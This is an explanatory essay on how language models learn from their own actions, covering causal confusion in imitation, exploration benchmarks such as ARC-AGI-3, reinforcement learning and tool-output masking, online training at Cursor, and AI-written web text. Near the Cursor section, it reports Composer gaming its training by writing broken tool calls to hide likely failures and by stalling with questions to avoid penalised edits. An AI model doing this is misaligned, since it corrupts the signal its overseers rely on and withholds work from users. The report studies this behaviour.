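A model that learned by predicting other people's actions can go wrong when it starts to act itself. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in the DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations*, traced the problem to information that the people had and the model lacks. An observer can learn from an expert's choices because the expert had reasons for them. The model's own choices carry no such information, but a model that simply continues a text treats them as if they were the expert's.

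Suppose that the training text consists of medical records in which 10% of patients have an infection. Doctors test every patient, the test is never wrong, and they treat only those who test positive. The records mention the treatment but not the test. A reader of these records who sees that a doctor treated a patient can rightly conclude that the patient had the infection:

P(infected|treat) = P(treat|infected) · P(infected) / P(treat) = (1 × 0.1) / 0.1 = 1

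Now the model has to choose whether to treat a new patient, whom nobody has tested. It gives "treat" a probability of 10%, since doctors treated 10% of the patients in the records, and the program draws that word at random. Because the text now reads "treat", the formula gives the same answer as before, and the model predicts an infection with certainty. The correct probability is still 10%, because the random draw depends on nothing about this patient.

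The correction is the one Pearl uses for interventions. In the records, the infection led to the positive test, and the test led to the treatment. When the model picks the treatment without seeing the test, that link is missing, so the calculation has to leave out the factor P(treat|infected). If a stands for the model's action, o for what it observes and z for the hidden state, the two calculations are

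P(z|a, o) ∝ P(z) · P(a|z) · P(o|z, a)

P(z|do(a), o) ∝ P(z) · P(o|z, a)

In the second, the model learns from the results of its action but not from the fact that it acted.

Enough evidence can repair the damage if the model was not already certain. Suppose the test detects 90% of infections and wrongly flags 5% of uninfected patients, and that 90% of infected patients had a fever on arrival, compared with 10% of uninfected patients.

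| | Own choice taken as evidence, perfect test | Own choice taken as evidence, imperfect test | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model writes anything | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After it writes "treat" | 100% | 67% | 10% |
| After it then reads that the patient had no fever | 100% | 18% | 1.2% |

A second sign as informative as the missing fever would lower the imperfect-test figure to 2.4%, compared with a correct value of 0.1%. With the perfect test, no symptom could lower the probability, because every treated patient in the records was infected.

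Ortega and colleagues simulated the effect in a standard gambling problem with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model describes a slightly erratic expert who knows the best machine and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. When the simulation took its own earlier plays as evidence of which machine was best, it tended to repeat them. In two of three runs of 20 plays, it kept returning to a bad machine, in one case playing it 19 times for five payouts. When the simulation treated its plays as interventions, it tried several machines and was mostly playing the best one by the end of all three runs.

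The simulation got stuck because the faulty calculation made it more confident in a machine each time it lost on it. In that calculation, playing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best one, compared with any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A play that pays nothing multiplies them by 0.25/0.75, or a third, so a losing play doubles the odds overall. The correct calculation uses only the factor of a third, so each loss lowers the odds.

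Language models face the same problem in principle. A text does not fully express its writer's intentions and knowledge, and a model learns in pretraining to infer them from the words. If the model wrote some of those words, the inference is wrong. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps telling a customer there are cheeseburgers, although the customer has corrected it twice. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text gives a lot of information about the hidden facts, and large when the text is ambiguous and the model cannot gather more information. A search tool should therefore help if the model searches before it commits to an answer.

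Their remedy is to change the training so that the model samples its own action and continues from it, while an expert who knows the hidden facts says what they would have done at that point. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, so the model learns what an expert would do after the model's own actions. This requires an expert during training, because a fixed set of records, however large, doesn't show what the expert would have done after choices they never made. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem in the same form, because it doesn't treat actions as evidence about the expert's knowledge.

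Brains have a mechanism that may serve the same purpose. Copies of motor commands, called efference copies, let the sensory areas distinguish the effects of the body's own movements from outside events. Some scientists think this is why people cannot tickle themselves. Kulveit and colleagues compare the lack of any distinction between a language model's inputs and outputs to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people experience their own actions as someone else's. The comparison only partly fits, because a language model's text contains an exact record of its past actions. But the model may lack a sign that these words, unlike the rest of the text, came from a system that lacked the writer's knowledge. Assistants do receive markers that separate the user's words from their own, and further training could teach them to read their own words differently.

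An acting system may not need to know what it did. Adams and colleagues' theory of movement does without the usual efference copy, and many active inference models follow it by making agents infer their own actions from what they observe. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compared such agents with agents that knew their past actions, on two navigation tasks in a grid world. The agents without this knowledge performed comparably, despite what the paper calls a severe disadvantage. But in a grid world, an agent that can see it has moved one square north can work out that it went north. As with Ortega and colleagues' language models, informative observations make up for much of the missing knowledge.

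### Early tests of exploration

Being able to request information is of little use to a system that doesn't know what to ask for. In 2024, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested this in *Can large language models explore in-context?* They described slot-machine problems in words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and let the models repeatedly choose a machine and see the result, with no training on the task. Most combinations of model and prompt failed. Some models settled early on one machine and never went back to the best one, and others spread their plays almost evenly without coming to favor any machine. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only with a prompt that asked it to reason step by step and included a summary of the results so far, computed by an outside program.

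The models that settled early behaved like Ortega and colleagues' faulty simulation, but a simpler explanation is that they always picked the machine with the best average so far. A player who does this can abandon the best machine after an unlucky start without treating any choice as evidence. These results are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but the summary helped GPT-4 succeed, and researchers later disagreed about how much help a model should get in remembering what it has done.

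*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested language models on Little Alchemy 2, a computer game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. Most of the models discovered less than human players, but o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, did better than people. The weaker models mainly tried elements they had used little, while people also favoured elements likely to lead to many further combinations. The researchers found signs that the models computed a choice's uncertainty in earlier layers and its usefulness for further discoveries only in later layers, so uncertainty could determine the choice before usefulness had much effect.

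Little Alchemy 2 rewards knowledge as well as exploration. Someone who has read that water boils can guess that fire and water make steam without trying it. Testing exploration alone requires games whose rules nobody could have learned from text.

### Learning a game by playing it

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designed its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to meet this need. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions of the benchmark as measures of "passive fluid intelligence" because they gave the solver worked examples of each puzzle. The third version consists of games with no instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced it, the player has to explore, infer the goal, build a model of how the game works and plan a sequence of actions. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, and each is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. *Schema* (2026), which tests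 a method for playing them, explains that successive levels combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles. There are 25 public games, 55 that the organisers use for their own evaluations, and 55 reserved for a competition.

The score depends on how quickly the player learns as well as on how far it gets. Suppose a game has L levels and the player finishes the first k. Let h_l be the number of actions that people playing for the first time needed on level l, and a_l the number the player used. The score is then

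score = min( Σ_{l≤k} l , Σ_{l≤k} l · min(1.15, (h_l/a_l)²) ) / Σ_{l≤L} l

Later levels count for more, and extra actions lower the score sharply because the ratio of human actions to the player's actions is squared. In a game with five levels, a player that finishes the first three as efficiently as a person scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it uses twice as many actions as a person on those levels, it scores 10%. A player that finishes all five levels with ten times the human number of actions scores 1%.

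Human testers could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but in the spring of 2026 the best AI model scored 0.50%. Part of the difficulty was in reading the grids, so the low score alone doesn't show that language models could not learn by acting. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from the generation that scored below 1% on the original benchmark, cleared every level, with a median of 24 steps against 23 for people. The copies were not exact, since some of the original puzzles depend on spatial relations that text can't reproduce. Five games are also a small sample, but a model that could not explore at all would have failed them.

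By September 2026 the picture had changed. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, received two very different scores from the benchmark's organisers on the day of its release, and most of the argument about them concerns the harness, the program that passes the game's screens to the model and the model's moves to the game. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and compacts long histories so that the model can reuse its earlier work. The organisers report scores for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

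| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In July, before the release, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining reasoning and turning on compaction tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on.

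Critics object that the higher score depends too much on the software around the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers pointed to a proprietary layer that rival developers cannot use. Constantin (2026) adds in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, a news report for The Next Web, that the organisers revised five of their metrics after the launch, which is a reason for some caution about the more detailed figures.

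The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, because it treats them alike. The Standard score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about half a year, so most of the progress did not depend on OpenAI's own harness. For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter score is more informative. A person who presses a button in an unfamiliar game remembers why they pressed it, but under the Standard harness a model loses its reason unless it has written it down. The table is consistent with this explanation. When the reasoning is preserved, more reasoning effort hardly changes the score, but when it is not, more effort raises the score a lot, perhaps because the model has to redo its earlier reasoning.

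The dispute also bears on credit, meaning how successful actions become more likely. A deployed model's weights do not change while it plays, so nothing it does in one game strengthens its tendency to do the same in the next. Within a game, however, if a move opens a door, the model becomes more likely to try that move on a similar door. It is learning from the effects of its actions, but what it learns is stored in the text and lasts only as long as the harness keeps that text. The organisers noticed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play, in effect writing a model of the game into its own input. An animal's brain, by contrast, changes as it learns, so the animal still has what it learned in a maze when it next visits.

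ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. So a system with fixed weights can learn how an unfamiliar environment responds to its actions, sometimes in fewer actions than people need. But developers train such models further after pretraining and before release, including on the results of the models' own actions, so these results don't show what pretraining alone can achieve. Nobody has shown that a model that has only been pretrained can play these games.

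TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November 2026 that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and that the organisers had confirmed the result. The Brazilian news site relied on a report by the technology outlet Wccftech and does not state which harness produced the score, so the gain over the earlier Astra may be 0.1 points (from 99.9%) or 37.3 points (from 62.7%). Users complained that in long tasks the new model repeated steps in a loop and stopped to ask strange questions.

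These complaints could hold even for a model with a perfect score, because the games are closed and deterministic. Live Science reports that the organisers warned that such puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. The games also do little to test for the flaw that Ortega and colleagues found, because a game shows the player at once what each move did, and the player is not imitating an expert who could see something hidden. In a hospital or a long software project, the results of an action may arrive late or never, and the model learned from records written by people who often knew more than they wrote down.

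## What changes when a model is trained on the results of its own actions?

A deployed model's weights stay the same, whatever it learns from its actions. Reinforcement learning changes the weights based on the results of the model's own outputs, which makes a language model more like an animal that learns by acting. How similar they become depends on what is rewarded and on whether the model also learns to predict the results of its actions.

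### Reinforcement learning as a closed loop

Suppose developers give a model a search engine to help it answer questions such as whether a swimming pool is open this evening. At first the model searches in 10% of its attempts. It is right 90% of the time when it searches and 50% of the time when it guesses.

In each round of training, a program samples several complete attempts at a question from the model and runs any searches the model writes. A second program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get that attempt's advantage. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the words in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the words in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. The next round uses the updated model.

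Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question. In one it searches and answers correctly, in another it guesses correctly, and in the other two it guesses wrong. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.5, so the search and the lucky guess both have an advantage of +0.5. Training comes to favor searching only over many rounds, because searching succeeds more often.

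Training of this kind raises the expected reward of outputs x drawn from the model, and its gradient is

∇E_{x∼p_θ}[ r(x) ] = Σ_x ∇p_θ(x) · r(x) = E_{x∼p_θ}[ r(x) · ∇log p_θ(x) ]

This is the term for changes in the data, which was zero in pretraining. Here the model produces the data, so D_θ is p_θ. The reward for a given output doesn't depend on the weights, so this is the only term.

The model's search query influences what it reads next, the passage that comes back is feedback, and the query gets credit by becoming more probable if the answer that followed was right. Early words also get credit for the later words they lead to, even when the model uses no tools. This helps with the Clever Hans problem in route-finding, because a wrong first step now loses the reward.

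The data also go out of date because they depend on the model's weights. Developers can reuse a web page throughout pretraining, but an attempt shows how one version of the model behaved. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on its programming model Code World Model, describes discarding attempts by any version more than 100 training steps old. Reward can also strengthen behavior that didn't help the model succeed. In CWM's training, gibberish sometimes became more common late on, because some attempts succeeded in spite of it and the reward strengthened everything they contained. The developers had to filter those attempts out.

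### The penalty for leaving the pretrained model

Reward alone would push the model towards whichever outputs earn the most. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. If one text earned the highest reward, the best possible model would write that text every time, even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, p_0:

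J(θ) = E_{x∼p_θ}[ r(x) ] − β · KL(p_θ‖p_0)

β sets how much reward the model must gain to justify a given departure. In the swimming pool example, if the penalty applies only to the choice between searching and guessing, the best search rate is 14% when β is 1 and 86% when β is 0.1. With no penalty, it is 100%.

Korbak and colleagues show that the distribution with the highest J is

p*(x) = p_0(x) · e^{r(x)/β} / Z

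where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into J gives

J(θ) = β ln Z − β · KL(p_θ‖p*)

Since Z doesn't depend on the weights, maximising J is the same as making the model match p*. This is an update by Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Dividing by −β gives −J/β = KL(p_θ‖p*) − ln Z, which has the same form as free energy, KL(Q‖P(z|s)) − ln P(s). The reward now acts as an expectation about which outputs are probable. If two outputs were equally probable before training and one earns β more reward, the target makes it e times as probable as the other. An active inference agent's preferences work in much the same way. Korbak and colleagues point out this connection and argue that active inference theories suit language models better than reinforcement learning does, because those theories treat the agent as a generative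 model. They note that other methods of matching a target distribution work well without being reinforcement learning, whereas maximising reward alone leads to collapse.

The objectives still differ in what the actions are for. In active inference, acting lowers −ln P(s). The corresponding term in the model's training objective, −ln Z, is a constant, so training the model is more like perception in that theory. The penalty also applies to the model's outputs, not to its errors in predicting its inputs. If a search returns a result the model had considered very unlikely, and that result leads to a right answer, training makes the model more likely to run that search. Unlike expected free energy, J gives no value to information for its own sake.

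The comparison is less exact when chance affects the outcome. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the equivalence for the whole sequence of an agent's states, but a model can match the target only if it controls everything in the sequence. Suppose an agent can book a seat through a reliable website for a reward of 0.6, or through an unreliable one that gives it a perfect seat half the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise crashes, for a reward of 0. It starts by choosing each equally often, and β is 0.1. The target puts 96% of its probability on sequences in which the agent picks the unreliable site and it works. The model can't make the site work, so if training maximises J given the site's real odds, the model ends up choosing the unreliable site only 27% of the time, because that site's average reward is 0.5. An agent that treated the target as a forecast would overestimate how often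 the unreliable site works.

Developers don't always use the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the pretrained one. The developers of Code World Model dropped it after finding they could prevent collapse by adjusting the limit on how far each update can raise a word's probability. Without the penalty, J is just expected reward, and the Bayesian reading no longer applies.

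### Why tool outputs are left out of the loss

An agent's training text contains words it wrote and words its tools returned. Developers often train only on the first kind, as Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did in *Search-R1*. Their model can search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia repeatedly, up to a limit, and each query returns three passages. The model receives a reward only if its final answer exactly matches the correct one.

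A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning with a search engine answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven sets. A comparable model that received passages automatically reached 30.4%, and one trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine reached 27.6%. The model with the search engine searched more often as training went on, although it was not rewarded for searching itself. A model can evidently learn to seek information because doing so leads to reward.

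The training procedure masked every word of the retrieved passages, meaning it left them out when calculating the loss. When Jin and colleagues removed the mask, the average fell from 43.1% to 34.3%. The unmasked version did not learn to predict the search results, so this drop does not show that learning to predict them harms an agent. The table shows, in simplified form, the weight that each kind of training gives to making a word more probable.

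| Kind of training | Words the model wrote | Words that came back |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on a record of the same exchange | 1 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning with masking | A | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning without masking | A | A |
| Reinforcement learning plus a prediction loss | A | A positive number |

Without masking, the procedure treats a retrieved Wikipedia passage as if the model had written it. After a failed attempt, A is negative, so the update makes the passage less probable even though it is exactly what the search returned. *R-Search* (2025) also masks retrieved text and gives a similar reason, that training on this text adds noise and pulls the model away from the intended objective.

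A masked agent reads the results of its actions, but its training never directly corrects its predictions of them. Animal brains probably do correct such predictions directly. The coupled mice in the virtual corridor learned how fast the walls should move when they ran, and according to Byrnes, a brain learns from prediction errors and reward together. Richens and colleagues' theorems imply that to perform well on many goals, a masked agent must still learn what its actions do, but a narrow task may require very little of this.

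### Training a model to predict what its actions do

Meta added a stage of training between pretraining and reinforcement learning for its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model. This stage covered 5 trillion tokens, and 30% of the mix consisted mainly of records of actions and their results. Some of these records came from running Python programs one line at a time. Each line counted as an action, and the values of the program's variables afterwards as the observation. If a program sets y to 1 and then adds y × i to it for i = 0, 1 and 2, the model has to predict that y stays at 1, then becomes 2, then 6. Meta collected these line-by-line records for more than 120 million functions.

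The developers also collected 3 million attempts by AI agents to repair or complete software, including the failed ones. The model learned to predict both the agents' commands and the computer's replies, although the developers masked a random half of the replies because they varied little.

Other language models had made these attempts, so Code World Model was not learning from its own actions at this stage. As with V-JEPA 2's robot recordings, this probably matters little, because a line of Python has the same effect whoever runs it. The finished model correctly predicted the output of 94.3% of the functions in the CruxEval test. It also solved 65.8% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified when it could write several solutions and submit the best-ranked one. These scores don't isolate the effect of predicting results, because the model had a great deal of other training in code.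 Its later reinforcement learning masked the computer's replies in the usual way.

Its developers trained an early version by reinforcement learning, selected its best successful attempts, and trained the original model to imitate them before the next round. Over successive rounds, the share of SWE-bench problems the model solved on the first try rose from 30% to 37% and then 43%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, tested more directly whether a model benefits from predicting the results of its own actions. They started with records of experts completing tasks. At each step, the model proposed several actions that differed from the expert's, and a program carried them out and recorded what happened. A model learning to book flights might enter an invalid date and get an error message. The model then trained to predict these results:

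L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action and s′ is what followed. The loss is the same as in pretraining, applied to text that the model's own actions produced, and it uses no reward. The model then learned to imitate the experts as usual.

In a second method, called self-reflection, the model compared the result of its own action with the result of the expert's action and explained in writing why the expert's action was better. It then learned to produce the explanation and the expert's action together. The table gives the results, in percent, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

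| Task | Imitation only | Predicting results first | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in text (ALFWorld) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Simulated science (ScienceWorld) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Using software tools (BFCLv3) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Using software tools (Tau-Bench) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Answering questions by searching (SearchQA) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
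| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Using websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

All the methods had the same number of training steps, so extra training does not explain the gains. Some of the gain could come from learning that the alternative actions were worse than the expert's. To check, the researchers trained a model to prefer the expert's action without showing it any results. It reached 53.1% on the shopping task, about half of the improvement. Another model, trained on explanations written without knowledge of what the alternatives led to, scored 25.0%, much worse than plain imitation. So the recorded results contributed something, at least in the shopping and household tasks where the researchers made these comparisons.

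After further training by reinforcement learning, the models that had first learned from their own actions outperformed the others on all three tasks tested. The gap narrowed in some cases during this training, but it never reversed.

The experiment supports the weak version of the claim about brains, since the models learned more after acting and seeing the results. But the loss didn't reward acting. Each model proposed its actions before training began, and the recorded results were then as fixed as pretraining text, so learning couldn't favour actions with predictable results. Testing whether it matters that the actions were the model's own would require a yoked comparison like the ones with kittens and mice, in which a second model learns from the first one's recordings.

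Two papers from 2026 bring prediction and reward closer together. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* describes a stage in which the model predicts the next state in recordings of its own attempts and reinforcement learning rewards accurate predictions. The method drops some of the transitions that are too easy to teach the model much. The reward is for the prediction, not for the action that led to the state. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* adds the prediction loss to reinforcement learning while the agent trains, as in the last row of the table on masking. Of these methods, this one comes closest to Byrnes's picture of the brain.

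A model can't always predict a computer's reply from the text alone, because much of the computer's state may not be in the text. For example, the result of running a test can depend on files the model has never opened. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) argues that in realistic settings a fixed prompt may omit the evidence that determines what happens next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes training agentic language models through interaction as an active and promising area of research.

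### Experience without a reward designer

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, make the best-known case for training on actions in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience, whereas today's models learned mainly from human data. In a talk reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton showed a video of an infant crawling around and examining his toys. He argued that the infant generates new knowledge, which a model trained on static text cannot do.

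Silver and Sutton want agents' rewards to come from signals in the world, adapted to what the user wants. Bo Wen, a researcher at IBM, agrees that agents should learn from experience. But in *The Missing Reward*, Wen (2025) argues that people would have to tune a different reward function for each goal, so the work would move from curating data to curating rewards. He uses Sutton's own "bitter lesson" against the proposal. In that 2019 essay, as summarised in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton argued that the biggest advances come from learning with massive computing power and little built-in human knowledge.

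Wen describes a laboratory assistant rewarded for finishing an assay quickly. When the mixture turns acidic, the assistant adds concentrated base, which may splash or ruin the enzymes. Engineers could add penalties for spills and overheating, but they would have to foresee every such accident. Wen instead proposes active inference, in which the agent would have preferences such as avoiding spills. By minimising expected free energy, it would measure the acidity before adding anything.

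Part of this answer only moves the problem, because someone still has to specify that spills are bad. Korbak and colleagues show that a reward r can be rewritten as a preferred distribution proportional to e^{r/β}, and a person who forgets to penalise a spill could equally forget to include it in the preferences. An animal gets its expectation of a 37 °C body temperature from evolution, but a language model has no comparable source for the preferences Wen wants it to have. His argument about information is stronger. An agent that values learning the acidity has a reason to measure it even in a situation its designers never rewarded, whereas a reinforcement learner must have learned in training that measuring leads to reward.

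### Models that learn from live use

Most training on actions takes place in simulated environments before release, but Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described two models whose weights it updates from its users' behaviour. The first, Tab, predicts a programmer's next action and suggests it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) reported that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. It said that most other providers released new models only every few months.

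They explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept with probability p, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Nobody trains it to state p, but to do well it has to estimate whether p is above that threshold. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

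In March 2026, Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the result before release. Cursor uses real people because users are harder to simulate than computers. In a test against the existing version, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the figures are the company's own.

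The loop is also slower and less personal than an animal's. A programmer's complaint can change the weights within hours, but only as one of a great many signals used to train a model that everyone shares. Cursor says it is exploring versions adapted to particular organisations.

Live training also taught Composer behaviour that Cursor did not want. The pipeline discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those attempts out of the training data, so they never counted against it. Cursor responded by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Its rate of editing fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

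## What happens when models are pretrained on text that earlier models influenced?

Cursor's models can learn from their users within hours. Pretraining has a much slower version of this loop, because the web pages that a model learns from now include text that earlier models wrote and text that people wrote in response to them. The data don't change during a training run, so the gradient term for changes in the data is still zero, but one run can now affect later runs through this text.

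### Outputs as actions

Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, argued that a language model does act on its inputs, because everything it receives in pretraining is text and what it writes can change the text that exists. On this view, every word a chatbot sends to a user is a tiny action. Kulveit and colleagues developed the argument in *Predictive Minds*.

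These actions can reach later text in four ways. Suppose a chatbot suggests adding vinegar to lentil soup. A food blogger pastes the suggestion into a web page. A cook follows the advice and posts a review of the soup. A supermarket's software feeds the chatbot's recipe into a program that writes product descriptions. Other people come to associate vinegar with lentils and mention the pairing when they write about cooking, perhaps without remembering where the idea came from. This puts more sentences about vinegar and lentils on the web, where developers may collect them to train the next model.

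According to Kulveit and colleagues, the loop was slow in 2023 because developers trained a new generation of a model only about once a year. Kulveit and Hadshar don't think it matters in principle that the results of one model's outputs reach a different model. In many feedback loops, the system changes between acting and sensing the effect, and people still call it a single system when its successive states are similar enough and the timing fits. An animal's brain, for example, has changed slightly by the time it senses the effect of a movement. On this reasoning, the difference between a brain and a series of models depends on how long the delay is, how many weights successive models share, and how much of the training data comes from earlier outputs.

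Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to tighten the loop for commercial reasons, in three ways. A model's published outputs could enter the next model's training data, developers could fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously while in use. Cursor has since made the last two, which are faster, possible for programming tools by training on its users' behaviour. The first became possible without any decision by a developer, when people began to put chatbots' writing on the web.

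### How much of the web language models have written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining. The snapshots date from January 2019 to August 2026. The researchers estimate that a language model had written or edited text on about 24% of the pages in the last snapshot. This share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

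Such estimates depend on detectors, programs that classify text as human or machine-written, and detectors make mistakes. If a detector catches a fraction s of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a fraction f of human ones, the true share of machine-written pages is

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Visokay and colleagues estimated the false positive rate f from pages archived before 2022, when almost nobody published machine-written text. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages but 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. If it catches 73% of machine-written pages and flags 30% of each group, then 37% of the English-only pages are machine-written, but only 3% of the mixed ones.

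The reported 95% interval for the overall share, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow, because the catch rate comes from collections of labelled text that may not resemble ordinary web pages. A second detector, run on pages containing English, did little better than chance in the fitted model, so the result depends mainly on one detector.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the same detector on English pages from the same archive. They found strong signs of AI authorship on 10% of pages in July 2026, far below the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages in August. Correcting for the detector's errors explains little of the gap. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human pages, roughly the rate in Pew's 2021 samples, and caught 73% of the others, the 10% would become 12.5%. Pew's false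 alarm rate was lower, so its researchers probably used a stricter threshold, which would miss more of the lightly edited pages. The share of English pages that count as AI-written could be anywhere from a tenth to a third, depending on how much machine editing it takes to qualify.

The share is higher among new pages than overall, because old pages stay online. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. By the end of that period, a detector classed about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew Research Center likewise report a share of over a third for pages published since ChatGPT's release. But they found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of pages, and those pages may not be typical.

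These numbers describe the raw web, which developers filter before training. According to Visokay and colleagues, about 6% of pages on .gov and .edu sites contained machine-written or machine-edited text, compared with 29.5% on .com sites. The share was 11.6% on sites with the most important links from other sites and 27.5% on the least connected sites. A developer who favours well-linked sites would therefore collect data with a lower share of this text than the headline figure.

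A deployed model can also receive this text through web search, without retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that a detector judged 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited for a set of questions in January 2026 to be AI-generated, and 42.7% of the references collected in June. So a chatbot that searches the web may well receive a page that it or another model wrote.

### Text that developers ask models to write or choose

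Developers also deliberately train models on machine-written text, usually called synthetic data. For example, Code World Model was trained on records of other models repairing software. These records contained new information because a real computer had responded to each command.

Models can influence training data without writing any of it, because some developers use a model to score web pages for quality and keep only the high-scoring ones. *AICC* (2025) lists DCLM-Baseline, a widely used collection of web text, as relying on this kind of filtering. The AICC corpus itself uses a model at an earlier step, to extract the readable text from a page's code. Suppose that half of all pages on a subject are formal and half are chatty, and that a filter keeps 80% of the formal pages and 20% of the chatty ones. Then 80% of the remaining pages are formal, even though people wrote every word, and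 the next model will learn that writing on this subject is mostly formal.

Developers are unlikely to give up filtering soon. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) estimates how much computation a developer would need for unfiltered Common Crawl text to produce better models than filtered text. The projections go up to about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

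Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution (*When Predictions Shape Reality*, 2026). *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, drops this assumption and studies predictions that change what they predict. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding models that do well on the distribution they bring about.

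Suppose a newspaper forecasts how many thousand people will visit a town's annual fair. If it forecast no visitors at all, 10 thousand would still come. But a higher forecast attracts more stallholders, whose stalls attract more visitors, so that on average

visitors = 10 + ½ · forecast

The newspaper uses each year's attendance as its forecast for the next year. A first forecast of 0 brings 10 thousand people, a forecast of 10 thousand brings 15 thousand, and a forecast of 15 thousand brings 17.5 thousand. Attendance keeps rising by smaller amounts and settles at 20 thousand, where the forecast and the outcome agree. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) calls such a fixed point performative stability.

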